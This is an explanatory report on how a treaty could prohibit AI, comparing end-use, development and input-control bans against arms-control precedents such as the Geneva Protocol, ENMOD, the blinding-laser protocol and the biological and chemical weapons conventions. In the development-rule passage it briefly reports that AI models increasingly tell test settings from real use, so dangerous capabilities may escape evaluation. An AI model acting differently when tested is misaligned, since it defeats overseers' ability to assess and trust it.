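# Prohibiting AI by treaty: particular uses or the development of the technology

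## What a treaty can prohibit, from research to use

States have used treaties to prohibit biological weapons, chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and other technologies. Such a treaty can forbid a particular use of a technology but leave everyone free to build it (an end-use prohibition). It can forbid the work that creates the technology (a development prohibition), or restrict the materials and equipment needed for that work (an input control). A treaty's scope is the set of acts, objects, purposes and actors that its prohibition covers. Much of the argument about a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) is about scope.

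### The stages of a prohibition

A treaty's prohibitions can apply at any stage of a technology, from research to use. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define arms control as covering the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons. A treaty can also cover testing, possession, transfer and inputs.

Treaties have mostly left research alone. European powers signed a series of agreements between 1868 and 1936 on exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and aircraft, but as Lamberth and Scharre point out, none of them tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 starts at development, the stage that turns knowledge into a working item. Under Article I, parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Article III also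 bans transferring them or helping anyone else to get them, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only use, so states could still build stockpiles. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans testing and leaves possession to other agreements. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies at an earlier stage, by trying to restrict access to the underlying technology.

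A prohibition at an earlier stage stops more harm, but it also tends to stop more lawful work, because most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention addresses this with a general purpose criterion, which forbids an item unless the holder intends it for permitted purposes and its type and quantity fit those purposes. AI is an extreme case of dual use. Lamberth and Scharre liken it to electricity, and they think a ban on all AI would resemble a nineteenth-century treaty against industrialisation. But they think states could prohibit some military applications, provided that the parties know exactly what the ban covers and can verify one another's compliance.

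### How developers make, release and copy an AI model

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers produce these weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A computation that produces a model from data in this way is called a training run. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Post-training needs less compute (computing power) than pre-training but a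 good deal of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The developer next combines the model with other software, such as a chat interface and filters against harmful requests, and deploys the resulting system inside the company or to customers. Customers often reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that carries their requests to a model on the provider's machines. Some developers instead release open-weight models, publishing the weights for anyone to download. The difference matters greatly for a treaty because a company can cut off an API customer, but nobody can recall the weights from everyone who has downloaded them. Once a model exists, making another copy only requires copying a file, so AI has almost no equivalent of the stage that older treaties call production, with its factories and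 stockpiles.

Keeping the weights secret does not fully prevent copying either. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation requires a stronger model that already exists, so it spreads advanced capabilities without directly extending them.

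People measure the size of a training run by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. If 20,000 chips each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is about 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days, since FLOP measures the amount of work and FLOP per second measures the speed. The count is a rough guide to what a model can do, and probably getting rougher. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, neither of which is included in a count of pre-training alone. This is a problem for compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which a rule would apply.

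### Baker's three control points

James Baker's *International law and advanced AI* (2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, reduces the stages to three points where binding international rules could apply: downstream uses, upstream development and industrial inputs.

His model for controlling uses is the European Union's AI Act, which bans some applications, such as social scoring, and regulates others according to their risk. This approach is attractive because it is simple. States name the harmful uses and can add to the list later if they agree. Such rules address deliberate misuse, but they do much less about a system that malfunctions, or that its developer can no longer control, during a permitted use. A treaty could narrow this gap by limiting the use of AI in critical infrastructure, but that would not address failures in the uses it still allowed.

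Rules on development apply whatever a model is for, so they can also address malfunction and loss of control. Baker's examples range from mild to severe. States could require developers to protect model weights against theft, or to notify other governments before training an advanced system. They could keep a model off the market until it passes agreed safety tests. The most severe rule would require developers to get approval from other states, or from a treaty body, before training began. Most of these are regulation, and only the last two come close to prohibition. For all of them, states would have to agree on which models the rules cover, since small models pose little risk, and revise that line as the technology changes. Baker also thinks a treaty would have to leave developers some way to keep building advanced systems safely, because states will want the benefits.

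Baker concentrates on compute rather than the other inputs, data and algorithms. Chips are physical objects that governments can count, track and withhold, and their supply chain is exceptionally concentrated. States could deny chips to a country that breaks the treaty or refuses to join it. They could also steer chips towards chosen developers, which might reduce the need for rules on development or use. But chip controls alone do little about existing models or a country that learns to make its own chips, so Baker would also limit the spread of AI systems and chip-making technology.

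Lamberth and Scharre are more doubtful about this last approach. They think AI is so widely available that an attempt to "bottle up" the technology would probably fail. But they are writing about AI in general, while Baker is writing about the chips behind the most advanced systems, so the two positions are closer than they seem. The equipment for a leading training run is not as widely available as ordinary AI, though it is less clear how long that will last. Bengio and colleagues report that distillation and methods for spreading a training run over several data centres have already made many projects less dependent on large central facilities. Input controls look strongest against the biggest training runs and weak against inexpensive models derived from the ones those runs produce.

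### One danger, taken through every stage

Suppose that states want to prevent AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues recount that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. In the table, a "hazardous model" is one that can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. This wording is illustrative and does not appear in any existing treaty. The treaty would place duties on states, and each state would then have to impose the rule on the people in the third column.

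| Stage | Prohibition | Whom it would restrain | What would remain lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | No one shall study how to make an AI model more useful for producing biological weapons. | Universities, company laboratories, independent researchers | Other research on AI and on biology |
| Development | No one shall train or post-train a hazardous model. | AI developers, including those who adapt other people's models | Training any model that falls short of that capability |
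| Testing | No one shall test an AI model by having it guide real laboratory work towards a biological weapon. | Developers, outside evaluators, biological laboratories | Written tests, and trials with harmless organisms |
| Production and possession | No one shall copy or keep the weights of a hazardous model. | Developers, data centres, anyone with a copy | Holding other models; deleting a hazardous one |
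| Transfer | No one shall publish or hand over the weights of a hazardous model, or offer access to it without effective safeguards. | Developers, websites that host models, exporters | A developer's own use; safeguarded access for customers |
| Use | No one shall use an AI model to make or obtain a biological weapon. | Every user, including governments | Building, owning and selling any model, and all its other uses |
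| Inputs | No one shall supply large quantities of AI chips to a buyer without a licence that rules out training a hazardous model. | Chip makers, exporters, firms that rent out compute | Small purchases and licensed large ones |

A prohibition on use is the easiest to accept and would add the least. The Biological Weapons Convention already has 189 parties, and its Article IV requires each of them to prohibit and prevent the development and production of biological weapons on its territory. Someone willing to break that law is unlikely to be deterred by a second one that mentions AI. A rule on transfer has a better target because it restrains companies that governments can identify and that have something to lose, at the last point when the weights can still be controlled. It would still allow a company to keep a hazardous model on its own servers, where it could be stolen.

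The rule on development would close that gap, but a developer may not know what a model can do until training is over. Even then, dangerous capabilities could go undetected, because Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish test settings from real use. In practice the rule would probably have to rely on something a developer can check in advance, such as the amount of compute or whether the training set contains certain biological data. Both measures would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

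Rules on research and testing are awkward because the people who try hardest to get dangerous biological help out of a model include those whose job is to find and remove the danger. A treaty would need to exempt them and provide some way to tell who qualifies. Chip controls are even less precise, because chips aren't specific to biology. Licensing them would burden developers of every sort, and a small model trained on specialised data might use too few chips to need a licence.

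### How a treaty comes to bind states and companies

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Before drafting one, states usually agree on a negotiating mandate that sets the purpose and venue of the talks. Wilson and Baum (2013) review the possible venues in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*. The UN General Assembly is the most common source of global treaties, but only member states and certain UN bodies can put an item on its agenda. Specialised agencies have narrower remits; the World Health Organization's public health mandate, for example, does not cover AI. Wilson and Baum lean towards a new international body that would first study emerging technologies and later draft a treaty.

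In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to take two more years to "elaborate" on a possible accord on autonomous weapons. That wording did not commit them to binding rules, although most countries supported work towards a treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* sets out the fairly standard steps after negotiators have a text. Adoption fixes the wording. Signature usually expresses an intention to proceed to ratification, and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents to the obligations by ratifying the treaty, normally after it has obtained approval at home and passed any laws it needs. Some treaties also permit reservations, which let a state exclude particular provisions for itself. The treaty then enters into force on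 the conditions it lays down, commonly a fixed number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is stricter and requires every state listed in its annex to ratify, so any one of them can delay its entry into force.

At a treaty conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text unless they have chosen another procedure by the same majority. Many conferences choose consensus, which lets any participating state block a decision by objecting. The United States had insisted on consensus for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates cross-border sales of conventional weapons, the NZ Herald reported. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria used that rule to block a text that Washington by then supported. A fallback provision allowed supporters to put the text to a vote in the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions,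 as DW (2013) reported. States could then begin to ratify it.

Adopting a treaty by vote therefore prevents a single state from blocking the text, but states that oppose it can still refuse to join. How much their absence matters depends on what the treaty bans. A ban on mines protects some civilians even if several armies stay outside it. A ban on developing the most capable AI would achieve little without the few countries where companies build such systems, no matter how many other countries supported it.

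Those companies are a further complication, because treaties place obligations mainly on states, and private companies now build nearly all of the most powerful models. Baker describes the usual solution, in which each party agrees to pass national laws that bind companies in its jurisdiction. A treaty could also impose duties on companies directly, but this is less common, and Baker expects states would still have to do most of the enforcing.

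### The question for AI

A treaty prohibiting AI must specify the stage at which the prohibition applies, and the states whose participation it needs must agree on that stage. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has raised the issue but resolved neither point. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, he asked governments to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Governments disagree about what the framework should guard against. Goldberg writes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that perceptions of the risk diverge sharply between developed and developing countries. A government worried mainly about autonomous weapons or surveillance could get much of what it wants from a prohibition on end uses. One that mainly fears a system nobody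 can control has to ask for a prohibition at an earlier stage, and the states that would give up the most are those where developers are closest to building such a system.

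## Treaties that prohibit a use and permit the technology

An end-use prohibition has to specify the forbidden act, the circumstances in which the ban applies (such as in war or against another party) and any minimum amount of harm. Since everything before use stays legal, a state can spend years building weapons in full compliance with the treaty, then break it by using them.

Wording matters a great deal in treaties that prohibit a use and permit the technology, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the Environmental Modification Convention of 1976 and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Of these three, only the Geneva Protocol was in force during a world war.

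### Poison gas and the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol began as a United States proposal, made in May 1925 at a League of Nations conference on the arms trade, to ban the export of gases intended for war. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) traces how this became a ban on use. Delegates had no good way to tell a war gas from an industrial chemical. They also objected that an export ban would leave countries without a chemical industry vulnerable to those that had one. A ban on manufacture might have met that objection, but the conference had no mandate for disarmament. A sub-committee at the Washington Naval Conference had also concluded in 1922 that nobody could prohibit research into new gases or restrict the manufacture of gases with peacetime uses. That left a ban on use, and on 5 June the American delegate suggested reusing the wording of a 1922 treaty that had never entered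 into force. The delegates added germ warfare at Poland's insistence and signed the protocol on 17 June.

The parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol accept a prohibition on "the use in war of asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare", and "agree to be bound as between themselves". The description of the weapons was deliberately broad and included "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". An earlier declaration, signed at The Hague in 1899, covered only gas delivered by projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that Germany used this gap to defend its chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915, because its troops had released the gas by opening canisters by hand.

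The phrase "as between themselves" severely limited the ban. As Zanders explains, it made the protocol a contract among its parties. A party had no obligations under it to a state that had not joined, a colony or an insurgent group, and could respond with gas if an enemy used gas first. Many governments made this explicit when they ratified, with reservations declaring that they would cease to be bound towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the protocol. For these countries the ban was in effect a promise not to use gas first. Such a promise gives a government a reason to keep a stockpile, since it cannot retaliate without one.

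According to Scharre and Lamberth, all the major powers had chemical weapons when the Second World War broke out, and Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Germany also developed nerve agents. Yet the armies fighting each other in Europe and the Pacific hardly used these weapons in battle.

The protocol probably deserves only some of the credit. The United States and Japan had not ratified it before the war, according to the notes to an online edition, *Geneva Protocol, 17 June 1925*. Scharre and Lamberth think the treaty helped because every side understands "no gas" in the same way, but they put more weight on what armies had learned from the previous war. In that war, gas had killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the dead, and had done little to change the outcome. Commanders expected that using it again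 would mainly bring gas attacks in return. The exceptions fit this explanation, since Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Germany used it to murder defenceless people in the Holocaust. Britain's restraint also had limits, as it planned to use gas if Germany invaded.

The stockpiles the protocol permitted therefore helped enforce it, but they protected only countries that had them or had an ally that did. The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions later closed this gap by banning the weapons themselves in all circumstances, and most parties have since withdrawn their reservations to the protocol.

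### Hostile use of the environment

The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) deals with a weapon that was still largely speculative at the time. In the early 1970s, American officials worried that future technology might let armies use the environment as a weapon. The United States renounced such methods in 1972, and the UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 1976.

The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) forbids "military or any other hostile use" of techniques for modifying the environment if they have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" and are used to harm another party to the convention. These techniques change the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes", for example by causing a tsunami or altering the weather. Under Article III, the convention "shall not hinder the use of environmental modification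 techniques for peaceful purposes" (National Security Archive copy).

The negotiators attached Understandings that define the threshold. The International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026) lists the definitions. "Widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres. "Long-lasting" means months, or about a season. "Severe" means serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, resources or other assets. The treaty joins the terms with "or", so an attack has to meet only one of them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which bans damaging the natural environment by any means of warfare, uses nearly the same words but joins them with "and", so it applies only to damage that meets all three.

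The dispute is about whether ENMOD should have a threshold at all, since any threshold implies that hostile acts below it are permitted. Suppose an army seeds clouds to wash out a mountain road and floods forty square kilometres for a week, without serious harm to people or property. The act is deliberate and hostile, but ENMOD does not prohibit it. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* mentions efforts to clarify or eliminate the restrictive words, but those words are still in Article I. Their definitions are in the negotiating record rather than the treaty, which gives a government some room to contest them. A defender of the threshold could answer that it keeps governments from bringing a complaint over every local flood. That is a reasonable argument for some threshold, but it doesn't explain why the minimum area should be as large as several hundred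 square kilometres.

The other conditions also exclude damage to a country outside the treaty and damage a government does to its own territory. Peace Magazine's *How Much is Too Much?*, a report on a symposium of diplomats and scientists held about fifteen years after the treaty's signing, suggests that ENMOD could forbid the bombing of oil wells in the Gulf. The fires might well pass the threshold, but it is less clear that starting them manipulates a natural process rather than simply polluting the area.

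Parties to ENMOD have shown little interest in settling such questions. At their 1992 review conference, they agreed that the treaty covers the hostile use of herbicides if it meets the other conditions. When the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted another conference, fewer than ten said yes, too few to convene one. The treaty is weak evidence that bans on use work, because few governments seem to have wanted to do what it forbids.

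### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were working on lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. In October 1995 states added a protocol on these weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits using any laser weapon "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is its only purpose in combat or one of several. The ban protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with corrective lenses. Parties also may not transfer such weapons to anyone, but the protocol does not forbid them to develop, make or keep the weapons.

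Sweden had proposed a wider ban in 1988, on all use of lasers against people, but it failed, according to a document in the ICRC's casebook on the law of war. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, reports that by 1994 Sweden had retreated and was assuring other governments that it had "no intention to deny access to or development of laser technology". The United States still opposed any protocol in January 1995. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers would outweigh any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. By September the United States was willing to accept a protocol, provided that it did not restrict lasers for targeting, range-finding and countering optical devices. Japan wanted the same protection for lasers used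 in guidance and measurement.

The ban on blinding lasers covers only weapons designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep using laser range-finders. An ordinary range-finder can injure the eyes of someone who looks into it, and a ban on all blinding would have put every crew that used one at legal risk. Armies gave up little by accepting the narrower ban because they could still use dazzlers, lasers that blind people temporarily and often achieve the same military purpose. Scharre and Lamberth also think that a rule about what a weapon is meant to do is more likely to last than one about technical details, which new inventions can make obsolete.

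The likelihood that blinding lasers would spread gave governments another reason to agree. The ICRC warned that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Experts it convened in 1991 estimated that only the advanced countries would have these weapons at first, and for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this reasoning persuaded militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

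The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, notes that the protocol requires feasible precautions against accidental blinding but does not restrict the use of lasers in combat. Under this narrow test, an army may aim a laser at a gunsight or binoculars even if a soldier is looking through them. A government could also claim that a blinding weapon was meant for attacking sensors, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove.

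Lasers that burn people to death are also lawful. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* calls this an apparent anomaly and disputes the ICRC's claim that blindness is uniquely beyond remedy. Another Just Security post argues that improving treatments may undercut that claim, and that international law should rely on principles rather than denounce particular technologies. But principles leave governments to argue about whether each new weapon is legal. Sweden made this point in 1994, when it explained that a general principle is not enough to settle that question for a specific new weapon. Although the protocol is morally odd, it has the advantage that soldiers know what it forbids.

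### Whether the laser ban is a precedent for autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch's memorandum argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It argued that states had banned blinding lasers before any army used them, because of worries that apply equally to autonomous weapons, such as cheap proliferation and danger to civilians. It added that the ban had not held back lasers in general, which surgeons now use routinely to correct eyesight.

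Crootof, a law professor, agreed in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that the laser ban had worked. She knew of no party that had violated it and no state that had used such a weapon in armed conflict. But she thought it had worked for reasons that did not apply to autonomous weapons. Drawing on her own study of past weapons bans and one by Sean Watts, she listed twelve conditions that favour success, such as that the weapon is ineffective, armies have another way to do the same job, the ban is clear and narrow, and others can identify violations. She found that blinding lasers met many of these conditions, while autonomous weapons met only one, an active public campaign. Armies already used some autonomous weapons, which could react faster than any human and operate where no human could survive. Inspectors would struggle to see how much autonomy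 a weapon had, and governments did not agree on how much was too much.

Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this in its memorandum, which conceded that blinding lasers were a specific weapon of modest importance while autonomous weapons were a broad class that might transform war. It concluded that the greater danger made a ban more urgent. Crootof objected that this did not show whether states would give such weapons up. She is right that a ban can be urgent without states being willing to accept it, and the features that make autonomous weapons alarming also make them hard to renounce.

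The argument about proliferation from the laser negotiations is a better reply. If rivals can soon copy a powerful weapon cheaply, its inventor may be better off if no one has it. The argument therefore appeals to a government's interests as well as its conscience. The United States also softened its opposition within months, once the text exempted the lasers it wanted to keep. To repeat this, negotiators would need an equally clear line between the autonomous weapons that armies value and those they could do without. Human Rights Watch was also asking for more than states had granted in 1995, since its proposed ban would cover development. Crootof herself favoured regulating autonomous weapons through a framework convention, with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation.

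### When a ban on use holds

The military value of the forbidden use seems to matter most in whether a prohibition holds. In the 1930s states reaffirmed that submarines must warn merchant ships before attacking and provide for their crews' safety. Everyone could see a breach of this rule, and several navies could retaliate, but the rule failed because obeying it put submarines in danger. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shell, and merchant ships could radio its position to the enemy. Scharre and Lamberth recount that Germany loosened its rules within weeks of the outbreak of war in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

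Fear of retaliation can keep armies from using a weapon even when it has some value, as it did with gas, but this restraint is fragile. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held off bombing British cities because he feared Britain would do the same to Germany. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake, and Britain retaliated. This kind of accident is less likely to undermine a complete ban, such as "no gas", than a rule that allows a weapon against some targets and forbids it against others.

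Retaliation and stigma require that others can detect a breach and identify who committed it. Doctors can examine gas victims, and Zanders notes that the Geneva Protocol provided the legal basis for UN investigations of alleged gas attacks during the Iran-Iraq war. A government accused under ENMOD of causing a drought could claim that the drought was natural. Laser injuries would be obvious, but proving a breach could require evidence of what the weapon's designers intended.

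Governments and industries have less reason to fight a ban that permits a technology's valuable uses. Those uses need not undermine the ban. Hunters and police forces routinely use expanding bullets, yet armies have mostly kept to the 1899 ban on using them in war. However, states that keep the technology also keep the means of breaking the treaty, and other states may get no warning of a breach. They can accept that risk if they would survive the first breach and could respond to it. If the first forbidden use might be catastrophic, they need a prohibition that applies earlier.

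## Treaties that prohibit development for a forbidden purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibit weapons from the development stage onwards. Their drafters could not outlaw the ingredients altogether, because vaccine makers grow dangerous microbes and factories use poisonous gases to make plastics. Both treaties rely instead on the general purpose criterion, under which the same item can be legal or prohibited depending on what its holder intends to do with it. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, observes that some definitions of dual use are based on the technology itself and others on its users and their circumstances. The general purpose criterion is of the second kind.

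### What the two conventions forbid

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, parties undertake "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" certain biological agents and toxins. The ban applies to types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

Applying this rule takes three steps. The first is to ask whether the item is a biological agent or toxin. Almost any candidate qualifies, because the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) includes artificial and altered agents and their components. The second is to identify the holder's purpose. Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example with vaccines, while protective work includes masks and detectors. The third is to check that the type and quantity of the agent or toxin fit that purpose.

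A second paragraph bans weapons and delivery equipment, such as sprayers, if they are "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for another hostile purpose. It has no allowance for small quantities. Governments have disagreed about what "designed" means. According to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the United States objected when another state reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the ban covered. In later talks on a protocol to the convention, the BWC Ad Hoc Group's draft still had rival wordings in brackets, one of which would have replaced "designed to use" with "loaded with". With that change, the ban might no longer have covered an empty spray tank.

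The Chemical Weapons Convention puts the criterion into its definition of a weapon. Article II, as published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and then only if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. The permitted purposes are:

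- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military activities that do not depend on using a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, which inspectors use to decide where to look, but the ban is not limited to these chemicals. The nerve agent used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 was not on the list of the most dangerous chemicals, but the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* explains that the convention prohibits the use of any chemical as a weapon.

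A ban that does not depend on a list can also cover inventions its drafters never imagined. James Revill of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research spoke of "the beauty of having a broad intent-based definition" in SIGNAL Media's *This Is the Law*. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the security organisation NTI, similarly reasons that a pathogen designed with AI would fall under the Biological Weapons Convention if someone meant to use it for harm. But NTI also notes that intent is hard to prove and that states can disagree about which agents qualify as weapons.

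### One toxin in a hospital and an army laboratory

Suppose doctors treat a disease with a toxin in doses of 10 micrograms. A hospital holds 50 milligrams, enough for 5,000 doses, and its patients and prescriptions account for that amount. An army laboratory in the same country holds 5 kilograms, enough for 500 million doses. Both conventions apply because the substance is both a toxin and a toxic chemical.

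The army claims that it is testing gas masks, which is a permitted protective purpose. Mask tests might use a few grams, and a real programme would have masks, test results and records of how much toxin each test consumed. If the laboratory cannot account for the rest, the stock has no peaceful justification and is an illegal weapon, even though nobody has put any of it in a shell.

Quantity is only evidence of purpose, however, and other evidence can outweigh it. If the army held 50 milligrams and had also built a device to spray the toxin over a city, it would break the Chemical Weapons Convention despite the small amount. A government that kept a single milligram to assassinate someone would also break the convention, because the treaty forbids that purpose.

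Neither treaty sets a general limit on quantity, but Article II has a numerical rule for factories. A plant counts as a weapons plant if it makes a chemical that is useful for weapons and for which the country has no lawful use above one tonne a year. Below that level, the parties have to argue from the circumstances, which is easier if someone can visit the laboratory.

### Where defensive research ends

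FAS's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* points out that Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research, whether offensive or defensive. The omission protects ordinary science, but it leaves the line between defensive work and weapons work hard to draw. Scientists who want to defend against an attack have to know what it might look like. They might make a microbe resistant to a vaccine in order to improve the vaccine, and for a while their work would be identical to that of a weapons laboratory.

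In the late 1990s a CIA programme built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. American officials considered the work defensive because they wanted to understand the threat. Critics replied that Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans developing such devices. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States greatly expanded its biodefence work. The Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006) warned that some experiments appeared to violate Article I.

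In 1996, the parties' review conference tried to clarify part of this boundary by declaring that open-air releases of pathogens and toxins are inconsistent with Article I if they have no protective or peaceful justification. But the declaration repeats the criterion without settling how to apply it.

Governments can exploit the uncertainty by calling a weapons programme defensive or by accusing another country's public health laboratory of being a weapons plant. In 2022 Russia alleged that Ukraine and the United States had violated the convention through biological research in Ukraine. According to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022), a formal meeting of the parties that September reached no consensus on whether the allegations had merit. Russia then complained to the Security Council and proposed an investigative commission, which the Council declined to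 create.

More openness might make such disputes easier to settle. The parties have agreed to exchange information every year, including declarations of any offensive or defensive programmes since 1946, according to NTI. But the 1996 conference found that some parties did not take part and others sent late or incomplete declarations.

### Whether the biological convention bans use

Article I also does not list use among the acts it forbids. The Geneva Protocol already banned the use of biological weapons in war, but many parties had reserved a right to retaliate. In 1996 Iran proposed adding use to the convention's title and Article I. South Africa argued in a paper listed by FAS that use already violated Article I.

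The conference took South Africa's approach and declared that any use of biological agents or toxins inconsistent with peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I". The reasoning is sound, since nobody can use a biological weapon without first acquiring or keeping one. UNODA now describes the convention as effectively prohibiting use.

Iran's amendment would have been clearer, but it would have bound only the states that accepted it, and the others might have claimed that use was still lawful for them. By interpreting the existing words instead, the parties avoided creating two versions of the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention had already avoided the problem by naming use in its text.

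### Incapacitating chemicals and the police

The chemical convention's exception for law enforcement caused a longer dispute. Article II defines a riot control agent, such as tear gas, as a chemical not listed in the convention's schedules that quickly irritates or disables people and whose effects wear off soon after exposure ends. Police may use these agents, but Article I forbids their use as a method of warfare (NTI's copy of the convention).

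The permission for police use also has limits. Chayes, Meselson and Smith, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, argue that every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical and therefore must satisfy the general purpose criterion. Crowley and Dando (2021), in *Regulation of Law Enforcement Use of Toxic Chemicals*, worry about equipment that spreads these agents over large areas, such as drones and a launcher that fires 30 tear gas projectiles in a salvo. They want the OPCW to determine which delivery systems the convention prohibits, since a device built for crowd control could also be used in war.

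It was less clear whether the police could use stronger chemicals. In October 2002 Russian special forces released an aerosol into a Moscow theatre where an armed group held hostages. The aerosol contained chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The operation freed hostages, but the chemicals killed 125 people, according to Quinn (2022), in *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. Some drugs of this kind, such as fentanyl, are considered safe when doctors control the dose. The OPCW's scientific advisers found that the safety margin can be very low in an aerosol, because the chemical spreads unevenly and has to work fast, and people react to it differently.

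Australia, Switzerland and the United States led an effort to close the gap. On 1 December 2021 the convention's members adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which declares such use "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". According to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021), 85 states voted in favour, 10 voted against and 33 abstained. China, Iran and Russia voted against. The decision needed two-thirds of the states voting, excluding abstentions, and would have fallen just short if abstentions had counted.

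Some states abstained because of the procedure. The State of Palestine (2021) said it did not object to efforts to prohibit this use of the chemicals. The states that voted in favour disagreed about the decision's effect. The Swiss government announced in its *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) that the decision forbids the practice. According to Quinn's *OPCW*, a summary of the conference, South Korea thought that the decision created no obligations and only recorded a common understanding.

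Russia's envoy objected that the decision contradicts the convention and does not specify the chemicals it covers, TASS reported. He said that about 10,000 such substances have uses in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other areas. The objection about unspecified chemicals is weak, because the decision only concerns aerosols for law enforcement and would not affect farmers or drug companies. The objection that it contradicts the convention is stronger, because a state that ratified a treaty with a broad exception can reasonably ask whether a majority may narrow that exception by vote. Supporters would answer that they were only explaining what the exception had always meant.

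*Treating People Like Roaches*, published by Law in Action, notes that the decision did not cover other methods of delivery, including darts. The decision also did not cover chemicals that act on other systems of the body. The ICRC and researchers at Bradford University have asked the members to extend it to both. Until they do, a government can still develop some incapacitating weapons and say they are for its police.

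### Whether the criterion prevents violations

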